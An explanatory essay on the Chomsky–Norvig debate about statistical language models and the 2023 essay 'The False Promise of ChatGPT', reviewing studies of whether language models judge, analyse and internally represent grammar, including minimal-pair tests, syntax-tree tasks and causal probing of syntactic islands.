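Norvig has the stronger argument on this example, although a defender of the switch can reply that English speakers drop pronouns in far fewer places than Spanish speakers do. English speakers drop them at the start of a sentence, but nobody says *she told me that was hungry*, while the Spanish equivalent is normal. So the exceptions follow a pattern, and the two languages do differ in their grammar. But explaining the pattern takes at least one more rule, and a theory that keeps adding such rules loses the simplicity that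 made it appealing.

He makes the same point about language change, using a joke from the linguist Steve Abney. English vowels shifted during the fifteenth century and after. If a mental switch set each vowel, a man who ordered ale in the same pub every day would one day be served eel, because his switch had flipped a day before the publican's. If vowels depend on probabilities instead, the change can spread gradually over two centuries.

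### What an explanation adds

Katz pressed Chomsky on whether probability could connect the noisy data that people receive with the rich structures in their minds. Chomsky replied that "there's nothing wrong with probability theory, there's nothing wrong with statistics" and that the question is what you use them for. He argued that an infant picks speech out of a mass of noise, while an ape, which could do much the same statistics on that noise, does not. He concluded that the infant must be looking for particular things, and he wants to know what they are.

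Chomsky recommends abstracting early. A biologist who wants to know how digestion works studies the normal system first and adds complications such as stomach flu later, rather than starting with data on everything stomachs do. Chomsky's example from language is *Instinctively, eagles that fly swim*. *Instinctively* modifies *swim*, even though *fly* is nearer and the nearest verb would be much easier to compute. For thousands of years nobody found this puzzling. He explains it by proposing that the part of the mind that builds sentences represents only how words group together, not their order. This is a bold claim to draw from one adverb, whether or not it is right, and it has implications that no amount of text could test, for instance about how the brain responds to invented languages with rules that count words.

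Norvig's essay contains a puzzle that shows the value of this more clearly than anything Chomsky said. When the US Supreme Court convenes, every justice shakes hands with every other. Each of n justices shakes n − 1 hands, and this counts every handshake twice, so the total is

$$h = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Alternatively, a table can list the handshake totals for zero to nine justices: 0, 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28, 36. The formula and the table give the same answers for every court that can currently sit, and Norvig calls them exactly the same theory. But if Congress added a tenth justice, the formula would give 45, while the table would have no entry. Someone who understands the reasoning behind the formula can also apply it to other problems. For example, hockey players shake hands only with the other team after a game, so two teams of n players make n² handshakes.

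A language model is more than a table of observed sentences, because it also covers new ones. Pereira's model refuted Chomsky's claim about "colorless green ideas" just by assigning the two strings different probabilities, regardless of how people process them. But predicting text well is only weak evidence that people produce sentences the way the model does, because very different mechanisms could produce the same text. To support that claim, researchers would have to test cases where the mechanisms would lead to different results, for example whether the model makes the same mistakes as people or has difficulty learning the same rules.

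Chomsky himself treats failed predictions as a sign that a theory is wrong, even when the theory is his own. He gave up his 1955 proposal because it put word boundaries in the wrong places, and he accepted the extra constraint about stress because it improved the predictions. Talking to Katz, he brought up the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose few hundred neurons biologists have mapped completely. They still can't predict what the worm will do, he said, "Maybe because you're looking in the wrong place." His objection is therefore to prediction that doesn't test a theory, rather than to prediction in general.

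Controlled experiments, which Chomsky prefers, can also mislead. He told Katz about an experiment from around 1640 in which someone dried and weighed some earth, grew a willow in it, adding only water, and then found that the dry earth weighed the same as before. Scientists concluded that water turns into wood, because they knew nothing of photosynthesis and had not thought of the air. Chomsky tells the story to show how much worse things would go with a computer and a mass of data about trees. But the experiment that misled the scientists was a controlled one, as was the laboratory work that led researchers to conclude that bees were colour-blind.

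Chomsky goes too far when he says that an ever closer approximation to the archives of *The Wall Street Journal* teaches us "nothing about the language". A model that predicts unseen text must have picked up some regularities, and a researcher can try to find out which. But Norvig's concession about billions of parameters still matters, because until someone does that work, we have only replaced one system that nobody understands with another. That is a poor result for a science of language and, for other reasons, a worry for safety.

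### Neither man made a forecast

In his examples, Chomsky granted that statistical methods could predict as well as anyone could want. At MIT he said that more tapes of bees would give "a better and better approximation", and he told Katz the same about text. He expected "maybe some effective engineering" to come of it. He did not predict in the 2011 exchange that language models would stop improving, though some people cite it as if he had. He came closest when he criticised AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s for hoping to achieve things that, in his view, required a real understanding of systems nobody understood. This suggests that some achievements have to wait for the science, but he did not say which.

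Chomsky also declined to say that machines cannot think. In his opening talk, he agreed with Alan Turing that the question of whether they can is too meaningless to deserve discussion. He compared it to asking whether submarines swim, which depends on how far you want to stretch the word.

Norvig wrote about the systems of the day. In the 2019 copy he reports that every major search engine and speech recogniser used trained, probabilistic models. In machine translation, a statistical system was clearly the best for all of some 4,000 language pairs except Japanese to English, where it roughly tied with a hybrid. He said that language needed a probabilistic model covering words, syntax, meaning, context and discourse. He did not say whether anyone would build one or what else it could do.

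The computational linguist Martin Kay, who was not part of the dispute, had been more definite in a 2005 speech, which a reader sent to Liberman while it was going on. Kay said that statistics over neighbouring words were a substitute for knowledge of the world, because nobody had a computer model of that knowledge. He called the result an "ignorance model" and advised his colleagues to have "only the most limited expectations of it".

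## What did the 2023 essay say ChatGPT lacks, and do its examples hold?

In 2011 Chomsky complained that statistical models of language explain nothing, but he allowed that they might predict very well. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) went further in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, published in *The New York Times* on 8 March 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They argued that programs of this kind cannot explain things or make moral judgements, and that these defects are "ineradicable".

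Much of the reaction treated the essay as Chomsky's own work. When Polychroniou (2023) asked him about it two months after it appeared, in *Noam Chomsky Speaks on What ChatGPT Is Really Good For*, Chomsky credited "the actual author, Jeffrey Watumull". He said that he and the other co-author were consultants who agreed with the article but did not write it. According to Oceanit (2023), a technology company, Watumull was its director of artificial intelligence. So Chomsky endorsed the argument, but the wording is not his, and in at least one place it is in tension with what he has said elsewhere.

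### The argument

The main argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. An intelligent being must be able to explain things. That means working out what is not the case and what could not be the case, as well as what is.
2. Machine learning programs describe and predict. They do not posit causes or laws.
3. Nothing limits what these programs can learn, so they cannot tell the possible from the impossible. They can learn that the earth is flat or that it is round, and (a claim that researchers have since tested) they learn languages no human could acquire as easily as real ones.
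4. Therefore their predictions will always be "superficial and dubious".
5. Therefore they lack true intelligence, and AI will not achieve it while such programs dominate the field.

The authors also argue, more briefly, that an intelligent being keeps its creativity within ethical principles. They say ChatGPT cannot do this, so it either endorses ethical and unethical decisions alike or refuses to commit to anything.

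The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which the authors hardly defend. The premise fairly describes how engineers first train a language model, because that training rewards only good predictions of the next word. But it doesn't follow that the trained network contains nothing like a cause or a law. Keeping track of causes might be the best way to predict what people write about them, just as translating is the best way to predict the end of a sentence that promises a translation. *The descendants of ChatGPT will eventually be smarter than us*, a blog post published the same day as the essay, asked why causal explanation should be impossible for every model of this type, and not only for ChatGPT. The authors give no answer beyond their description of what machine learning is.

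The flat earth is a poor example for the third premise. The essay says that humans, unlike machines, are limited in the kinds of explanation they can rationally conjecture. But people have believed in a flat earth, so that idea is evidently within the limit. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI on the theory of AI safety, objected in *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, a reply from the same week, that any learner will pick up falsehoods from false data.

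Step 4 combines two different criticisms. A prediction is superficial if it has no explanation behind it, and dubious if it is likely to be wrong. The premises support "superficial" at most. Chomsky told Polychroniou that with more data and more parameters "the simulation of behavior will improve". The essay also mentions correct scientific predictions by machines, which the authors dismiss as "pseudoscience" because no explanation comes with them, so a prediction can deserve that label and still be reliable.

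### Three abilities under one name

The authors treat "intelligence" as a single thing, but they deny ChatGPT three separate abilities: having a human grammar, explaining causes, and judging morally. People can have one without the others. On Chomsky's account, children have most of their grammar by the age of three or four and acquire it without noticing. Few children that age could explain why apples fall or defend a position on the ethics of settling Mars. A machine might likewise explain gravity well without having a human grammar. The authors appeal to "the science of linguistics" for their conclusions about ChatGPT, but linguistics can support only the one about grammar.

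The word "explanation" is also confusing, because Chomsky's old complaint was that a language model *is not* an explanation of human language, while the essay's complaint is that a language model *cannot give* explanations. A comparison he made in the May 2023 interview shows how different these complaints are. Biologists study how desert ants and migrating birds find their way. Chomsky imagines a man called Tom Jones who tells them that their problem is solved, because airline pilots navigate just as well or better. The biologists would laugh, since they can learn nothing about ants from an airliner, but the airliner still reaches its destination. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT could be able to explain gravity even if we could learn nothing from it about how children learn English.

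Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, rejects even the claim about human language. *Generative Linguistics and Generative AI* (Fong, 2025) quotes a 2025 lecture in which Hinton said of people and language models that "We understand in just the same way". He added that critics who speak of a statistical trick "don't actually have a model of what understanding is". The second remark is partly fair. In the 2023 essay, Chomsky and his co-authors do have a criterion, which is explanation, but they never say what a machine would have to do to meet it. Hinton's own claim needs evidence about what happens inside brains and networks, which fluent answers cannot provide.

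### "John is too stubborn to talk to"

The essay's example from grammar is the sentence *John is too stubborn to talk to*. English speakers take it to mean John is so stubborn that there is no point in talking to him. If you add one word, to make *John is too stubborn to talk to Bill*, John becomes the one who won't talk. The authors thought a language model "may well" misread the short sentence as meaning that John refuses to talk to someone or other.

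They based this on an analogy. *John ate an apple* can be shortened to *John ate*, which still means that John ate something. A learner who treated *John is too stubborn to talk to Bill* the same way would remove *Bill* and conclude that *John is too stubborn to talk to* means that John won't talk to some unspecified person.

This is a real puzzle about how people interpret sentences, but it gives little reason to expect a model to fail. People often use *eat* without an object, but nobody writes *John talked to* as a complete sentence. When nothing follows *talk to*, as in *she is easy to talk to* or *I need someone to talk to*, the person being talked to usually appears earlier in the sentence. A model that learns how words are distributed therefore has plenty of evidence for the right analogy. A follower of Chomsky can answer that something must lead the learner to compare the sentence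 with *easy to talk to* rather than with *John ate*. That again raises the question of inductive bias, which is a good one, but it doesn't give us grounds to expect the wrong answer.

The authors printed a long exchange with ChatGPT about Mars, but no test of this sentence. Other people tried it immediately. In *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, a user put the question to ChatGPT less than forty minutes after the thread opened. The answer was that John is unwilling to listen to others or change his opinions, and that it is "difficult or impossible to communicate with John". Aaronson tried it too. He reported that the model seemed to decide correctly, from context, whether the string was a whole sentence or a fragment. (As a fragment it can have the other meaning, because the next word might be *Bill*.)

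Both tests are weak evidence. The MetaFilter user reported a single attempt, and a model could produce a similar paraphrase from the word *stubborn* alone. Aaronson did not print the answers he got. Neither reports trying the version with *Bill*, which would have shown whether the model kept track of who talks to whom. In *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, a defence of the essay, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concedes that ChatGPT was so erratic that single examples prove little. Still, the authors were responsible for checking their own prediction, and they offered no answer from a model.

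Testing today's models on the same sentence would not settle the matter either, because the essay gives the correct reading and has been on the web since 2023, so it is probably in their training data. New sentences of the same form would make a better test. For example, *Maria is too angry to reason with* means that other people can't reason with Maria, while *Maria is too angry to reason with Tom* means that Maria can't reason with Tom. A model that interpreted dozens of such pairs correctly, with different verbs and adjectives, would have learned the pattern.

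The authors expected the misreading because, they wrote, these programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax". But by their own account, a child builds a grammar unconsciously, and linguists then have to work hard to make it explicit. Explaining the rules is therefore a different skill from following them. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, makes this point with his five-year-old, who uses language very well but cannot diagram a sentence or say what makes one ungrammatical.

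The claim that language models cannot explain syntax is also out of date. Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023) tested four models in *Large linguistic models*, a paper they later extended to newer systems. They wrote new sentences for the test so that no model could have memorised the analysis. One was *Eliza wanted her cast out*, which can mean that Eliza wanted her plaster cast removed or that she wanted another woman expelled. They asked each model whether the sentence was ambiguous and, if so, for a tree diagram of each reading in X-bar theory, a notation that goes back to Chomsky. Three linguistics graduate students marked each answer right or wrong, and the majority verdict counted.

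All four models identified the ambiguity in Eliza's sentence, but only o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, drew trees that showed it properly. GPT-3.5 labelled *her cast* as a noun phrase in both of its trees, and GPT-4's trees were too muddled to interpret. The full test had four tasks of 30 items each, three on syntax and one on the sound patterns of invented words. Beguš and colleagues found that o1-preview did much better than the others overall, though it was often far from perfect. They suspect the difference comes from its *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps it writes out before answering.

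GPT-3.5 was the model behind ChatGPT when the essay appeared, so the authors were probably right about that system, but they were mistaken in calling the defect ineradicable. Success with English trees is limited evidence, though, because linguists have published a great deal about English in this notation, and a model can learn to apply it from their work. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) describes a harder benchmark in which models had to work out a grammatical system from examples. They struggled to find explicit rules, especially without prior knowledge of the language. A model that can state a rule correctly also does not necessarily use it when writing.

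### The falling apple

The authors use an apple to show what they mean by explanation. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds a cause and a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would have happened if things had been different. The authors give the example "The apple would not have fallen but for the force of gravity" and call that "thinking".

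Writing such a sentence can't be enough to pass, because any chatbot trained on a physics textbook could do it. The authors don't report asking ChatGPT about the apple. A good answer wouldn't have changed their minds either, since they would have attributed it to the prediction of probable words. So the apple example illustrates their definition but doesn't test ChatGPT against it.

They support the definition with the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that scientists look for "powerful and highly improbable theories". Language models produce probable text, so the authors think that they are heading in the wrong direction. But "probable" means two things here. In Popper's sense, a theory is improbable when it says a great deal and could therefore turn out to be wrong in many ways. For any two claims A and B,

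$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

Before anyone looks at the evidence, a theory that covers both apples and planets is no more probable than the part that covers apples. A language model instead estimates which words are likely to come next. After a question in a relativity textbook about why apples fall, the most probable continuation is Einstein's theory, which the authors call "highly improbable".

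Their point is stronger for theories that nobody has published yet. In 1910 Newton's answer was the most probable one, and a program that only imitated the writing of 1910 would have kept repeating it. The second premise was supposed to establish whether a model trained on prediction can do more than imitate.

The best defence of the essay came from Marcus, who argued that correct behaviour does not reveal how a system produced it. A broken clock is right twice a day without any working representation of time. A Markov model might produce text that was 80% grammatical, but nobody would say that it understood grammar. Psychologists studying the mind therefore look at errors and unfamiliar cases. Marcus mentions Minerva, a language model that could handle two-digit arithmetic but could not multiply four-digit numbers at all. He concluded that it did not understand multiplication and was matching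 stored examples, which are more plentiful for small numbers. Norvig's table of handshakes has the same weakness.

The MetaFilter user who tested the "stubborn" sentence offered a subtler comparison. Suppose that aliens communicate by placing tokens on a grid, and that the grammar of their language happens to match the rules of the board game Go. If they "talked" to Lee Sedol, a Go champion, they might conclude that he was intelligent. They would be right, but they would be wrong to think that he understood their language as they did. Marcus treats the conclusion that a system uses an alien method and the conclusion that it has no real ability as one, but the first can be true when the second is false.

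Marcus's rule is sound, so quoting one good answer from ChatGPT is not an adequate reply. But the rule also limits what errors can prove. Hinton made this point to Marcus on a mailing list for machine learning researchers. Someone had asked ChatGPT how many legs the rear left side of a cat has, and it answered four. Hinton asked a young man with a learning disability the same question, and he also said four. Hinton then asked whether anyone would conclude that the man had no understanding at all. Marcus agreed that people can understand some things and not others, but said this did not answer his point about the clock.

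A similar objection applies to the Minerva example. Most people who can multiply two-digit numbers in their heads fail with four-digit ones, even though they know what multiplication is. Chomsky attributes such failures to performance rather than competence. Anyone who accepts this explanation for people needs a reason to reject it for machines.

Thomas Dietterich, another machine learning researcher in the same exchange, took a position between the two. He thought ChatGPT was competent in patches and incoherent between them, and that it would be much stronger if it could fill the gaps using general causal models. He asked how a system could learn such models, and how anyone could test whether it had.

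One way is to change something that is constant in the training text. An experimenter could describe a world in which red things fall and blue things rise, and ask what happens to a falling red apple that is painted blue halfway down. A model that repeats ordinary physics will get this wrong, while one that can reason from a stated cause will answer that the apple slows, stops and goes back up. (The experimenter would have to specify whether the invented law concerns acceleration or speed, because if it concerns speed, the apple might rise at once.) Success in one such world would prove little, but success in hundreds of them, with laws that no one had written down before, would be hard to explain by stored examples.

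*An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) places the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that language models do more than predict words. It argues that we know exactly how engineers built these models and know that this construction is enough to produce their language, so it would take "extraordinary evidence" to show that they contain any cognitive processes. This seems too strong, because knowing a model's general design doesn't tell us which computations it has learned to carry out.

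A commenter on Aaronson's blog argued that ChatGPT only seems to interpret and explain. Aaronson replied sarcastically that language models only seem to write working code, too. He was right about code, because a program that runs correctly is working code whatever produced it. The commenter answered that appearance and reality stop matching when circumstances change. It matters in practice how a model reaches its answers, because knowing this gives us some idea of what it will do in a case that nobody has tried.

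### Would it be moral to terraform Mars?

The essay's moral example is a conversation in which Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to terraform Mars, or transform it so that humans could live there. ChatGPT summarised the arguments on both sides and concluded that it depends on one's perspective. When he asked for ChatGPT's own perspective, it replied that an AI does not have one. Finally, he asked whether its moral indifference was immoral. ChatGPT answered that it had no moral beliefs, and that the humans who design, train and use AI are responsible for keeping it in line with their principles. The authors saw "something like the banality of evil" in this and compared the last answer to the excuse of just following orders.

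They contrast ChatGPT with Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that posted racist and misogynistic messages after internet trolls fed it offensive material. Because Tay said too much and ChatGPT says too little, they conclude that such programs are "constitutionally unable to balance creativity with constraint".

However, they also write that ChatGPT was "crudely restricted by its programmers" to keep it from adding anything new to controversial discussions. If so, its evasions are poor evidence of what the program could do without the restriction. Aaronson agrees with them about the cause. He says OpenAI chose this behaviour and imposed it through *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. ChatGPT was a consumer product, and he thought the people who condemned it for dodging controversial questions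 would have condemned it much more loudly for answering them. Aaronson reports no experiment, and he disclosed that he was on leave from his university to work at OpenAI, which gave him both inside knowledge and an interest in the dispute.

The authors could reply that the programmers had no better option. If a program cannot reason from moral principles, its developers can only let it say anything or stop it from saying much, so the restriction is a symptom of the defect. But this reply assumes that ChatGPT could not reason morally, which is what the conversation was meant to demonstrate.

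ChatGPT's statements about itself are no better as evidence, because its developers could have trained it either to deny having moral beliefs or to profess strong ones. The authors have particular reason not to rely on its denials, because they hold that ChatGPT produces likely words without insight into anything. If that is true, its claim to be amoral doesn't come from insight into its own nature.

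A fairer test would examine the model's decisions rather than its statements about itself. Researchers could write new moral dilemmas and ask the model for a decision and the principle behind it. They could then change details that should not affect the decision, such as people's names or the order of the options, and then details that should. If the decisions changed only when the stated principle required it, the model would have shown some ability to reason from moral principles. That result would not show that the model cared about those principles or would act on them outside the conversation.

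When Polychroniou asked whether the lack of a moral faculty made AI less of a threat, Chomsky answered that AI engineering could pose severe threats unless people controlled it carefully. He gave the example of no longer having humans judge the alarms that automated missile-defence systems raise. Going by the historical record, he said, "that would be the end of human civilization".

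## Do chatbots know the grammar of the sentences they write?

The 2023 essay ended by charging ChatGPT and similar programs with "linguistic incompetence", an odd charge given that they rarely write an ungrammatical sentence. But a program might be fluent without knowing any grammar, just as Marcus's broken clock can show the right time without keeping time. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that a program could not pass by fluency alone. Some ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, while others compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences of a minimal pair. These methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

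### Asking and measuring

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, contrast *I ate an apple* with *I eated an apple*. Suppose, with invented numbers, a model gives the first sentence a probability of 1 in 10 million and the second a probability of 1 in 10 billion. The grammatical sentence is 1,000 times as probable, so the model passes.

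Suppose researchers ask the same model whether each sentence is grammatically correct, and it gives "yes" a probability of 90% for *ate* and 70% for *eated*. Its most likely answer is "yes" both times, so it gets one right and one wrong, which is no better than guessing. The model does distinguish the two sentences, but researchers who record only its answers will miss the difference.

People who favour measuring probabilities point out that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical tests more than grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could have learned as much about sentence structure as any other model and still be unable to answer. Dentella and colleagues anticipated this defence, arguing that if believers in machine grammar can dismiss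 any test that works on people, nothing could prove them wrong. That would be a good objection if the believers had no test of their own, but they use minimal pairs, and a model can fail on those too. A model that regularly gave *eated* a higher probability than *ate* would not have learned the past tense of *eat*.

### The exchange in PNAS

In a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dentella and colleagues tested three OpenAI models on 80 sentences, ten for each of eight constructions. Half of the sentences were ungrammatical. One of these, slightly shortened, was *The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired was stolen later*, which needs another verb, such as *won*, to connect the athlete to the trophy. The researchers gave the models each sentence ten times between November 2022 and February 2023.

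| Model | Correct answers | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% |

None of the models did better on the ungrammatical sentences than guessing, which would score 50%. Text-davinci-003 accepted nearly every grammatical sentence, but also more than four-fifths of the ungrammatical ones. The models also changed their answers about one time in five when the same sentence was repeated. Counting only each model's most frequent answer did not help, because that answer was usually "yes". Eighty native speakers who judged the same sentences did far better on the ungrammatical ones, and their answers became steadier with repetition.

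Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, tested the same constructions by comparing probabilities. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the feature under test. The two davinci models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in all or nearly all of the pairs, except with *centre embedding*, the kind of nesting in the trophy sentence. People also got only 47.1% of the centre-embedding sentences right.

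The probabilities also predicted which sentences people would accept. Researchers usually express a probability as *surprisal*, its negative logarithm, so an unlikely sentence has high surprisal. The lower a sentence's surprisal compared with its partner's, the more people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models.

Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. For example, 43% of the human participants accepted sentences like *Gary still perhaps drives to work*, which Dentella and colleagues had marked as ungrammatical. Other sentences counted as errors only if *themselves* cannot refer to one person, but many English speakers use it to refer to one person.

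Finally, they gave the models the instructions that people had seen, which asked for one of two letters instead of a free answer. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. The davinci models still scored close to chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the human participants, even by the original answer key.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that the new test had made the task easier. They argued that models should judge one sentence at a time, as people had, and that if surprisal reflects grammar, there should be a threshold above which sentences are ungrammatical. The best thresholds they found classified only 60% and 58% of the sentences correctly, almost exactly what the davinci models had scored when asked. They also found that Hu and colleagues had counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as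 a correct answer of "C". That is not a judgement about grammar, but they quote only this case and do not say how many others there were.

The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) sides with Hu and colleagues, arguing that the pair results call for strong qualifications to the negative findings of 2023.

All of these models are old now. The original team later tested ChatGPT-4, in September 2023, on four constructions that had given earlier models trouble. *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2025) reports that it got 80% right, against 76% for people. Its lead came entirely from the grammatical sentences, where it scored 93.5%. People did better on the ungrammatical ones and changed their answers less often (9.6% of the time, against 12.5%). The test sentences had been online for months, so ChatGPT-4 may have been trained on them. Dentella and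 colleagues doubt that larger models alone will close the remaining gap.

Some of that gap may come from uncertainty about whose standard to apply. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* reports that GPT-4o's judgements matched those of ordinary speakers, but moved towards the linguists' answer key when the researchers asked for the judgement of someone with a PhD in syntax. It also reports perfect scores for o1-mini and GPT-5 on a deliberately difficult comprehension task. Llama-2-70b, a much older model, also scored perfectly when the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to the right and wrong answers.

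### Why pairs work and thresholds fail

Leivada and colleagues were right that no threshold separates good sentences from bad. But a threshold would fail even for a model with a perfect grammar, as Hu and colleagues showed in their 2025 paper. They assume that a speaker starts with a message *m* and usually puts it into words correctly, but sometimes slips. The probability of a sentence *s* is then

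$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

where *g* records whether the speaker followed the grammar.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that speakers slip once in 100 sentences and that each message has ten equally likely slips. The correct sentence for a message then has a probability of about 0.99 × P(m), and each faulty version has a probability of 0.01 × 1/10 × P(m), or 0.001 × P(m). Within a minimal pair, P(m) cancels out, so the correct sentence is 990 times as probable as the faulty one, however strange the message is.

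When two sentences express different messages, P(m) does not cancel. If one message is a million times as common as another, an ungrammatical version of the common one will be about 1,000 times as probable as the grammatical version of the rare one. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gave *The moon emerge* a higher probability than *The moons emerge*, presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon.

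Hu and colleagues tested the theory on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. In the English data, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability about 80% of the time. When the researchers pooled the sentences, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. So Chomsky's broader claim of 1957, that grammatical and ungrammatical strings would be scattered throughout a list ranked by probability, is largely true of neural models too, but this doesn't show that they lack grammar.

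A model that scores 80% on sentence pairs still gets one in five wrong, though some of these errors may come from flawed pairs. One published collection pairs a sentence about bruised apples with *The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence*. The two sentences have almost nothing in common, so comparing their probabilities reveals little about grammar. Hu and colleagues removed such mismatches before comparing models with human ratings, and found that pairs with larger differences in probability tended to have larger differences in acceptability.

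### Can models do a linguist's work?

Beguš and colleagues tested a separate skill, explicit analysis, with sentences such as *Eliza wanted her cast out*. These are the shares of correct answers from their four tasks.

| Task | o1-preview | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a tree for each reading of an ambiguous sentence | 0.63 | 0.33 or less |
| Draw a tree for a sentence with repeated nesting | 0.87 | about 0.36 |
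| Draw a tree that shows where a phrase has moved from | 0.93 | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| State where a sound rule applies in an invented language | 0.63 | below 0.14 |

One of the nested sentences was *The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented*. O1-preview drew an acceptable syntax tree for it. When asked to add another layer of nesting, the model produced *the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote*, which is grammatical but almost unreadable. People rarely write sentences like this, so the model had few to copy.

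The task on movement used sentences such as *When do you think she will arrive?* *When* refers to the time of arriving, not of thinking, so linguists put a mark called a *trace* at the end of the sentence, where *when* would be if it had not moved to the front. O1-preview put the trace in the right place. GPT-4 added a second *think she* to the end of the sentence, and Llama 3.1 scrambled the words.

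For the sound task, the researchers invented 30 small languages of 40 words each. In one, which included the words *affo*, *amessi*, *abya* and *hao*, consonants such as *f* and *s* double between two vowels. O1-preview found the rule. Llama 3.1's rule doubled these consonants before any vowel, which the single *h* in *hao* contradicts. GPT-4's rule limited the doubling to unstressed vowels, although nothing in the words indicated stress. Since the prompt named the relevant sounds, the hard part was finding where the rule applied. These languages existed nowhere else, so the results are better evidence of reasoning than a syntax tree for an English sentence. But o1-preview, the best of the four models, failed on more than a third of the languages.

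In 2025 Murphy and colleagues argued that even frontier models fail to capture fundamental principles of linguistic structure. Futrell and Mahowald criticise one of the prompts Murphy and colleagues used, though they admit to cherry-picking it. In the prompt, *glart* can refer to a group of alien creatures and also to the action of pleasing, and the model has to judge whether *Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts* is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, weren't sure how to answer. The prompt doesn't specify whether the verb *glart* takes an object, or whether its subject is the creature that pleases or the one that is pleased.

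Futrell and Mahowald tried the prompt on newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, gave the answer Murphy and colleagues had intended. It added that the analysis would change if the subject of *glart* were the creature being pleased, the reverse of English *please*. The answer is impressive, but Futrell and Mahowald do not generally endorse testing models with single prompts. One success does not refute a whole set of experiments, though it does show that a failure in 2025 may not last.

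They also point out that a model might use one system to answer questions about grammar and another to write ordinary text. If so, a perfect tree would not show that the same analysis guides the model's own sentences. Researchers have to examine the network itself to find out what guides them.

### Changing a sentence from the inside

Researchers can look inside the network by training a *probe*, a simple classifier, to recognise grammatical sentences from the network's internal numbers alone. The probe might respond to how probable a sentence is rather than whether it is grammatical. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes a way to check this by training the probe on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relies on probability will then do badly on new sentences. Even a probe that passes shows only that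 the network contains information about grammar, not that the network uses it.

Researchers test whether a chatbot uses grammatical information by changing its internal numbers and checking whether its output changes. *Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) applies this method to *syntactic islands*, which are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot normally be moved out of. In *I know what she smiled at*, the word *what* fills a gap after *at*. Most people dislike *I know what she hates art and loves*, where the gap is in the second half of a phrase joined by *and*, but they accept *I know what she looked down and saw*, which has the same outward form.

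Islands matter to this dispute because children hear little evidence about them, yet all adult speakers respect them. The linguist Cedric Boeckx wrote that they offer "perhaps the strongest case" for a mental module specific to language.

Boguraev and Mahowald first checked whether models' predictions for these sentences match people's judgments. The sentence can end after *I know what she looked down and saw*, so a full stop should be likely and *it* unlikely. If *that* replaces *what*, the pattern should reverse. The size of the reversal measures how strongly the model predicts a gap. Across 25 models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters, this measure's correlation with human ratings of 33 such phrases ranged from 0.54 to 0.80. The models matched the intermediate ratings as well as the clear cases.

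The researchers then went inside three of the smaller models. They ran a model on *I saw what she got* and again on *I saw that she got*, and recorded the list of numbers at the same point in each run. Call these lists **s** and **b**. They then changed **b** in a single direction **a**:

$$\mathbf{b}' = \mathbf{b} + (\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{a}$$

If **a** has length 1, this replaces the part of **b** that lies along **a** with the corresponding part of **s** and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if **b** is (2, 5), **s** is (7, 1) and **a** is (1, 0), the result is (7, 5). The researchers used training to search for the direction in which this swap most reliably changed the prediction. After the right swap, the model predicted a full stop after *I saw that she got* instead of an object, as though the sentence had contained *what*. As a control,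 the researchers ran the same search with the correct predictions reversed, to check that the method could not produce whatever result they asked for.

They found these directions using only ordinary questions, then applied them to the phrases with *and*. The swap worked well where the model already predicted a gap, as in *looked down and saw*, and poorly where it did not. So the models process the acceptable cases with the same mechanism they use for ordinary questions, and something blocks that mechanism in islands.

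A further search found directions that control the blocking. Changing them made a model treat an unacceptable phrase such as *what she baked cookies and won* more like an acceptable one. Phrases that people rated between acceptable and unacceptable also fell between the two along these directions, although most of those phrases were not used in the search.

To see what GPT-2 was tracking, the researchers ran 100,000 snippets from old books through it. On the acceptable side, *and* tended to link steps in a single event, as in "crept up and stolen", and words such as *to* and *for* were near it. On the other side, *and* only listed things, as in "meat and bread". The researchers suggest that English has two slightly different *and*s, an idea similar to one a linguist proposed in 1967.

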